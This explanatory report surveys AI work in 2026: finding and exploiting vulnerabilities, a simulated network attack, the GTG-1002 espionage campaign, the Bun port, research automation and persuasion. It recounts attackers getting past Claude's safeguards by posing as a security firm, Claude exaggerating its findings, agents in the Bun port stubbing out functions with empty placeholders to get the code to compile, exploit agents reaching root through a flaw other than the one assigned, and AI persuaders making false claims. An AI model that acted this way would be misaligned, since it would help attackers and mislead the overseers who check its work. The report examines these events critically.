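Finding vulnerabilities means reading a program's code, or feeding the program strange inputs, until something looks wrong. Some of the suspected vulnerabilities are harmless. A line of code may look dangerous even though another part of the program already blocks every input that could cause trouble.

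Researchers confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it on a running copy of the software with a reproducer, which is a short program or a set of steps. An exploit also uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. The Linux project requires a reproducer with every report of a security flaw. Its guide advises serious doubt about any AI-assisted report whose reproducer doesn't work, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026).

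Repairing the flaw means writing a patch, a change to the code that removes the mistake without breaking anything else. The maintainers then have to review the patch, test it and merge it into the official version, and users have to install the update. Many take months, and some old devices never receive updates.

Attackers and defenders do the same work until they confirm a flaw. A working exploit proves that the flaw exists, but it can also be used in an attack. Even the patch helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was, and they can then attack anyone who hasn't updated. Researchers therefore usually practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish only after a repair or a deadline.

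### Firefox and Claude Mythos Preview

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic says this is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the project, so it wasn't fully independent, but it had no reason to exaggerate the faults in its own product.

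In April, Anthropic published the findings of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Experts and automated tools had missed the flaw for decades. Anthropic couldn't describe most of the other flaws because nobody had patched them yet, but it published cryptographic hashes of some reports so that it could later prove it had them at the time.

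Anthropic also reported that its models had become much better at writing exploits. A month earlier, it had said that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

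Mozilla had already patched all the flaws, so this experiment was a test rather than an accomplishment. The model could exploit the same flaw in many attempts, so the 181 successes don't represent 181 different flaws. The exploits worked against a JavaScript shell, a program that runs the engine without the rest of the browser. An attacker would usually also have to escape Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised web page can do. These conditions applied to both models, so they don't explain the improvement.

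OpenAI has had similar success with Firefox. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the company's GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 high-severity vulnerabilities in the browser and helped write the patches, and that Mozilla has since fixed them all. Because Mozilla fixed them, these flaws are better evidence than most of the much larger number OpenAI reported in Linux.

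### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps each user's programs separate from other users' programs. It has more than 40 million lines of code, and Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers depend on it.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated search of this code for local privilege escalation flaws, which let somebody with an ordinary account on a machine become "root", the user who controls everything. An attacker on the internet would first need to get an account, for example by stealing a password. OpenAI ran the search in mid-October with a model it had not yet released, which ITPro identifies as GPT-6 Cyber.

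A first group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. This left about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. A second group read those lines and listed possible flaws, which took 12 hours. Other agents then spent 30 hours trying to trigger each suspected flaw on isolated virtual machines. The most promising ones went to agents that tried to write exploits for a standard desktop version of Linux with its normal protections switched on. The system also wrote a patch for each flaw it had managed to exploit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the counts:

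| Stage of the October run | Number |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws listed | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a test machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave root access | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Distinct flaws patched in the official kernel after ten days | 61 |

The agents' lists of suspected flaws were unusually accurate. The agents reproduced about 75% of the flaws, and only 3% of the rest came from mistakes in the model's analysis, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Some of the flaws the agents couldn't trigger may therefore also be real.

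OpenAI calls the pipeline autonomous, which is fair for the stages from the first search to the draft patch. But people designed those stages, and OpenAI says its security researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the maintainers.

The review was necessary because the agents sometimes exploited the wrong flaw. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but people found that 20 of these reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. Those 20 exploits did take over the machine, but patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped them. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added a separate check that each exploit used the assigned flaw.

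The maintainers have publicly confirmed only a small part of the total. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had patches in the official kernel, another 43 had patches waiting to go in, and 299 had been publicly reported and discussed. If these groups don't overlap, they total 403, or about 43%. OpenAI says it has sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious, and is still sending the rest. There seems to be no later public count of how many the maintainers have accepted.

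It is also unclear how many of the 403 flaws OpenAI found first. TechRadar takes the figures to mean that some of the flaws weren't new, and OpenAI thanked other researchers for contributing findings. If other people independently reported many of these flaws, that confirms the flaws were real but makes OpenAI's search less original.

Only OpenAI has vouched for the other 545 flaws, but its account is fairly detailed. The company has described how its agents tested each flaw and has promised to give the evidence to people who can check it. Maintainers would soon notice a large number of false reports, so the true figure seems unlikely to be far below 948.

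### How much of this is new?

Earlier OpenAI models have done the same kind of work. GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 exploits that gave root access. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 for $513,690, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux*. The October run produced 948 for $1,213,430, so the cost per exploit fell from about $3,100 to $1,280 in three months. The higher budget therefore explains only part of the increase. Some of the rest may come from changes to the pipeline rather than from a better model.

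OpenAI compares this $1.2 million cost with prizes at hacking competitions, which have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this type. At those prices, its 948 exploits would be worth between $19 million and $66 million. Nobody would pay that, because the prizes are high only while such exploits are scarce. The $1.2 million also understates the full cost, because it covers computing at the prices OpenAI charges its customers but not the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and reviewed its output.

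OpenAI also tested the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a hardened kernel, which has extra protections and fewer ways in. The pipeline produced 21 exploits in less than five days of computing, for $32,936. Google had accepted 26 exploits from all kernelCTF participants so far in 2026. It hasn't accepted OpenAI's 21, but the result would be impressive even if only half of them were valid.

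There is also some evidence that the methods are original. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them, and the outside kernel experts they consulted hadn't seen them either. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the same number of exploits in July, so these may be the older model's work. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, so other experts can't yet look for earlier examples of the techniques. Bloom could do that when OpenAI claimed to have solved ten Erdős problems.

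The report appeared one day before OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Cyber, and TechRadar thought it read partly as marketing for that model. It probably was, but it is still useful evidence because the Linux maintainers will check each of its claims.

Other models have also found many flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including Linux. Each new version of the Linux kernel used to fix about 500 CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and now fixes nearly 2,000. Most of these aren't dangerous, because the kernel project assigns CVE numbers generously, but that was also true when each version fixed about 500.

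According to the Linux kernel's revised security guide, flaws found with AI tools tend to reach several researchers at once, often on the same day. The kernel team therefore treats such flaws as public from the start, discussing the repair openly and keeping only the reproducer private. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, from It's FOSS, explains that other people are probably already working on an exploit, so secrecy would only delay the repair.

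If several researchers with different tools find the same flaw on the same day, an unreleased model isn't needed to find it. GPT-6 Cyber may be ahead of public models mainly in how many flaws it can process and how reliably it can turn them into exploits. OpenAI could test this by giving a public model the same budget and pipeline, then publish how many of the 948 flaws the public model missed.

### Can repairs keep up?

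An unrepaired flaw is more dangerous once someone has discovered it, especially if several people have. Whether AI makes software safer therefore depends partly on how quickly maintainers can deal with reports of flaws.

In the Patch the Planet project, OpenAI and partners such as the security company Trail of Bits look for flaws in open-source software and help fix them. Trail of Bits engineers set the goals and refined the prompts, while GPT-5.5-Cyber selected which parts of the code to test and which weak leads to drop. OpenAI says that setting up the test system took less than a day, and that the engineers estimated it would have taken several weeks by hand. That estimate comes from people working with OpenAI, and setting up a test system is only the first step in finding and fixing flaws.

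Linux may be starting to catch up. In November its creator, Linus Torvalds, said that AI-written fixes made up much of a recent update. He also said that, according to the maintainer of BPF, one part of the kernel, fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports, though most other areas hadn't reached that point (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, 2026). Smaller projects have fewer people to sort good reports from bad ones, and some have stopped paying for reports because they received so many worthless ones generated by AI.

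OpenAI's researchers warned that, for the near and medium term, anyone with enough resources and an ordinary account on an out-of-date Linux machine should be treated as if they had root access. This is a forecast, not a report of actual attacks. It follows fairly directly from the cost of an exploit, since $1,280 is trivial for a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

### Attacking a simulated network

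An exploit is usually only one step in an attack on an organisation. The intruder has to get in, find out what is on the network, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and reach the data without losing track of the plan. Finding flaws in source code doesn't test most of these skills.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network for them to attack. The full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

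Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as that between 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time. But a single success shows that a model can complete the attack, because it would not get through 32 different steps by luck.

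Small improvements in per-step reliability also have large effects on a task this long. If all the steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that completed the whole attack 30% of the time would succeed at about 96% of the steps, and one that completed it 60% of the time would succeed at about 98%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an agent can often try again after a failure, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a model could go from usually failing to usually succeeding without much warning.

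The simulation was easier to attack than a well-defended network. No security staff were watching for the intruder, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The designers had also made sure that a route to the end existed, while a real intruder may spend weeks on a network without finding one. The institute said it couldn't conclude from the results that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

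But many real networks are poorly defended. Small companies, schools and hospitals often have nobody watching at night, and some run software with flaws that became public years ago. The simulation may be a reasonable guide to attacks on these targets. A criminal can also try thousands of organisations and needs to break into only a few, so a success rate of 30% per attempt would be very high. To learn more about better-defended networks, the institute would need to run the same test with a human team defending the network and count how often the team noticed the model in time.

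### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Spies had used an AI system against real organisations before any of these tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

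According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work. The human operators chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while Claude looked for weaknesses, tested them and sorted the stolen data. The operators got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm. This lie was difficult to detect because defensive testing and espionage require many of the same actions.

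Security experts outside the company doubted parts of this account. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which threat reports normally include. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that other organisations could look for on their own networks. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why attackers could get so much work out of a model when honest users couldn't. Other critics pointed out that the group relied mostly on common tools that defenders already know how to detect.

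Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had first said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude actually made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was probably unintentional, but it made the attack sound far faster than it was.

The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Ordinary hacking software has run automatically for decades, and it would also do most of the work in many attacks if work were measured by the number of individual actions. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, but probably not everything they did without it. The few decisions that people made may also have mattered much more than the thousands of small actions that followed.

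Anthropic's own report included evidence that the attack was not fully automated. Claude often exaggerated its results. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its findings, much as OpenAI's researchers later had to check the exploits from the Linux run.

The campaign probably took place, since Anthropic had access to the accounts and conversations and had little to gain by inventing a story in which its own product helped spies. Its description of how much the model did alone is less reliable, because a company that sells AI systems benefits when people believe they are powerful, and no victim or independent investigator has published the evidence that would settle the question.

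### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI grades the dangerous abilities of its models under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. The two grades for computer security are High and Critical. OpenAI had graded earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September 2026, it graded GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models to receive that grade.

A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only a general goal. Both criteria describe capabilities, so the designation doesn't mean that Astra has attacked anything. It is also unrelated to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging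 Face.

The Linux run came about six weeks after the designation and probably used a different model, so it can't have been the basis for OpenAI's decision. But it shows roughly how demanding the definition is. GPT-6 Cyber found hundreds of zero-days in one critical system, but mostly on a standard desktop version rather than a hardened one, and all 948 require an account on the machine. The 21 exploits against the hardened kernelCTF version come closer to the definition. To meet its first part, a model would have to repeat this across many systems and also find flaws that let an attacker in from outside.

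Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave OpenAI a lot of room for judgement, as the CB-1 and CB-2 biology thresholds do for Anthropic. Astra's designation is more believable than a claim that it had fallen just short would have been, because it obliges OpenAI to add safeguards that cost money and delay sales. But the designation is not entirely against OpenAI's interest, since it is also good publicity with customers who want the most capable model for defending their own systems.

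## What have they done in software engineering and AI research?

Frontier AI developers also use their models to write ordinary software and to do AI research. Most of this work stays inside the companies, so outsiders know it mainly through the companies' own statistics. A large exception is the port of Bun, an open-source program that Claude translated from one programming language into another in May 2026. Anyone can inspect the old code, the new code and the tests.

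### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, outside a browser. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, depends on it. Jarred Sumner, who also prompted Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, created Bun. Anthropic bought it in December 2025.

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which the programmer decides when the program should release each piece of memory. If the programmer forgets, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if it releases memory too early, it may crash. Rust prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that contains them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) writes that he was tired of fixing such bugs one at a time. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that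 three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate it by hand.

That estimate may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite expected to take nine months can take two years because other people keep adding features to the original.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner tried this procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

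At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once and produced 1,300 lines of code a minute. None of this code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed before moving on to the tests.

Bun's developers had written those tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions of Bun. The Linux suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, the Rust version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports, and Sumner merged it into the project.

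Sumner mostly planned and supervised. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents that shared a copy of the code kept undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. When he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before merging, he checked that the tests were running and compared a lot of the Rust with the Zig himself.

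The computing up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. That excludes Sumner's salary and the considerable work done after 14 May. The first stable release in Rust, Bun (2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The team spent some of that time on new features and unrelated repairs, so the translation alone took between 11 days and three and a half months, depending on what counts as finished.

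The team found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and says it has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, both languages have a command for checking an assumption. Zig always runs the expression inside that command, but the Rust command Claude chose drops it from the finished program. Claude translated one such line almost word for word, so some web developers' pages stopped updating properly during editing. The mistake was easy to miss because the version programmers use for testing still worked.

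By July the team had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port had fixed. In one test, building the same small project 2,000 times used 6.7 gigabytes of memory before the port and about 0.6 after it.

People outside the team have confirmed that the new version works. Prisma, which runs customers' applications and databases, had found that the old Bun leaked memory and that database connections never recovered after a pause. It tested the Rust version for the same faults, was satisfied, and launched a product on it. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program.

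Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports one of critics' two main objections, that somebody changed some of the tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't rule out edits. The history of every test is public, so outsiders can settle the question.

The other objection is about maintaining the code from now on. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint from just before the August release, long-time user Piirainen pointed to more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Most of the recent changes came from automated accounts. He also objected to the number of "unsafe" blocks, passages where the programmer takes over some of the memory checks from Rust's compiler. In July, Sumner had said that these made up about 4% of the code and that most were single lines connecting Bun to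 older libraries. Piirainen's worry about maintenance seems more serious, because a program can pass every test and still be hard for people to maintain. It will take years to find out whether this one is.

The port is therefore a well-documented accomplishment of an unreleased model, the early version of Claude Fable 5 that Sumner used. But the task suited the model unusually well, with two advantages that someone designing a new program doesn't have. The old program specified what every function should do, and an agent could use the tests to check quickly whether it had succeeded, much as it can use Lean in mathematics.

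### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code first appeared in February 2025. In January 2026, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share was between 70% and 90%, while one engineer, Boris Cherny, put his own at 100%. The May figure falls within the January range, so it is unclear from these figures whether the share rose between the two months.

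In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that autumn several articles quoted him as saying this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that the prediction had not come true, even if generously read as applying only to Anthropic.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The Bun port shows how large the overstatement can be, because it added about a million lines in 11 days but was meant to leave the program's behavior almost unchanged.

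In September Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

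"Leads" is a misleading word for AL4, because leading a research project ordinarily means deciding what it is for, and a model can reach AL4 by carrying out somebody else's idea. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AL5 would require a system to identify the problem itself, work out what to do, then build, test and deploy the solution.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is also hard to interpret. A task counts at the "leads" level only once the model reaches a threshold. The rise could therefore reflect a large improvement in the model or, if many tasks are of similar difficulty, a modest one that brought them all past the threshold at about the same time. Anthropic would have to publish scores for individual types of task before anyone could tell which.

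Another problem with the ratings is that Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model may give too much credit to work by another copy of itself, or accept an agent's confident account of what it achieved. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, then report how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

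Anthropic has also measured how much its models can speed up a training program, the kind of software that produces an AI model. The speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive models, according to Gaugr, a software company's blog that relays Anthropic's numbers. Anyone with the program can check the result by timing it, but the result depends heavily on how slow the program was at the start. Engineers have already worked hard on the software that trains commercial models, so it probably has far less waste left to remove.

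In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to the news site gentic.news. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in the spring. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

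### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

The definition is close to Anthropic's AL4, since a person provides the task and the system does most of it. In OpenAI's own data, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A system that needs that much help can still be useful as an intern, but few managers would call its work automated.

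OpenAI wrote the definition and also judged that the company had met it. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That goal will be harder to assess because a researcher is expected to choose good problems as well as solve them.

### Can agents do research when nobody has defined success?

AI agents have done best on research problems with a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. Two people are too few to represent researchers in general. Agents also have an advantage on problems with a numerical score, because they can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises it.

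In an August 2026 study, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested AI agents that do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents worked on ten target failures, which are particular ways a model can go wrong, and the study compared their results with those of 28 human researchers. This is a broader test than one problem and two people, but the comparison isn't direct. A direct comparison would require people and agents to work on the same failures with the same time and computing power, and judges to mark the results without knowing who had produced them. Otherwise, a better score may come from different conditions instead of better research.

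Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on work closer to ordinary science in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering without human researchers, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected them in both cases. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

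Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, since a system that succeeded half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. The original authors were demanding judges because they had thought hard about the same questions, and they might have undervalued an approach unlike their own. But they were better placed than almost anyone to notice a weak experiment or an unjustified conclusion, and they had no product to sell. Both companies have released stronger models since July, and repeating the test with those models would be more informative than debating these results further.

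Models show some signs of getting better at research judgement. Anthropic compared the next steps its models and researchers chose during research sessions. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, gentic.news reports. The earlier figure is close to chance, so this is real progress if the judging was fair. But choosing the next step in a project a person has already set up is much easier than deciding whether the project is worth doing, or noticing after a month that it is not.

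### Why eight times the code has not doubled the pace

Anthropic estimates a much smaller overall effect than one would expect from its figures for code. In its August risk report, it said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September it again found no sustained doubling of its development pace due to AI.

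An engineer can merge eight times as much code while the company's research goes less than twice as fast, because writing code is only part of research. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the working time goes on tasks that AI can speed up, and that AI makes those tasks *s* times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

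If coding used to take half of the time and is now eight times faster, the whole job is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the job would be only twice as fast, because the other half of the work would remain. The table applies the formula to other shares.

| Share of time that went on coding | Overall speed-up if coding is 8 times faster | Overall speed-up if coding is instant |
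|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

These are illustrations, since Anthropic hasn't published the share for its own staff. But the bottleneck it describes fits the formula. The Next Web and The Decoder both report that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Research also has to wait for experiments, and writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run that takes two weeks on all the available chips.

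This also reconciles the results of Kirgis and colleagues with the companies' reports. Their agents could do the engineering, which is what the code statistics and the training-program test mostly measure, but they failed to produce results that experts would accept. A company can benefit greatly from such agents as long as its own researchers supply the questions and throw out the bad answers, but those researchers then limit how fast it can progress.

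The limit may not last, because an organisation can automate some of its reviewing and planning as well as its coding. The table shows that the gains grow as it does so. Raising the automated share from 50% to 75% increases the speed-up from 1.8 to 2.9, and raising it to 90% increases the speed-up to 4.7, even though the AI is no faster at any single task. METR made a related criticism in its spring review, arguing that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The September finding is therefore good evidence about Anthropic's pace up to then, but weak evidence about its pace a year later.

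### Who can check these figures?

Bun is open source, so outsiders could examine the port, but they can't examine the rest of Anthropic's code, the Slack messages behind the index, or the tasks that OpenAI's intern completed. In each case the company did the work, chose the measure, applied it and decided which results to publish. Anthropic has encouraged other developers to release similar figures, but two companies could each report 26% and mean different things, because each would divide its research into tasks differently.

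The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate automation. A high figure impresses investors and customers but alarms regulators and members of the public who fear that AI will escape human control. The finding that its pace had not doubled is reassuring and therefore convenient for Anthropic, but it also makes the company's products look less powerful. It is hard to guess from these interests whether the errors make the reported figures too high or too low.

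Anthropic has let one outside organisation, METR, look more closely at how much AI was accelerating the company's research in October 2026. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the assessment that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so readers have an independent judgement but can't retrace how METR reached it.

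Publishing the missing evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what it meant.

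## What have they done in persuasion, forecasting and military work?

Most persuasion, forecasting and military work takes place outside the AI companies, so other people hold the evidence. Researchers and competition organisers have published measurements of how well AI systems persuade people and predict events. Armed forces have published far less about what the systems do for them.

### Persuasion

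The best evidence on persuasion comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, neither of which sells an AI system. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards to get a preferred result.

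In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers counted only how much further the other participants' ratings shifted than the control group's.

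The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose their own topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Who did the persuading | Number | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
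| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 13 |

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person belonged to. The coached debaters had practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

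The models seem to have won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The researchers changed length and speed together, so this experiment can't show which mattered more.

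False claims could also persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing when their partner had made something up.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

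Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The ratio also compares increases over the control group, so total donations presumably differed by a smaller factor. But the gap of 14.7 pence between Claude and the canvassers is too large to be chance. The experiment therefore produced a small accomplishment as well as a test result.

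The effects had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

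The setting also favoured the AI in some ways. The persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and the canvassers were presumably more used to speaking than typing. The researchers paid strangers to take part, whereas a political campaign would have to find voters willing to chat for 14 minutes. The experiments are strong evidence about such text conversations, but they don't show that an AI system could swing an election.

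Other researchers can recheck the statistics but can't read most of the conversations. The institute doesn't share transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them with the measured shifts to train a more persuasive model.

### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup, open to both people and AI systems. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

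The win came sooner than many people expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) had said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI systems might pass them by mid-2027. That projection could still be right, because it concerned a different benchmark and a selected group of professionals.

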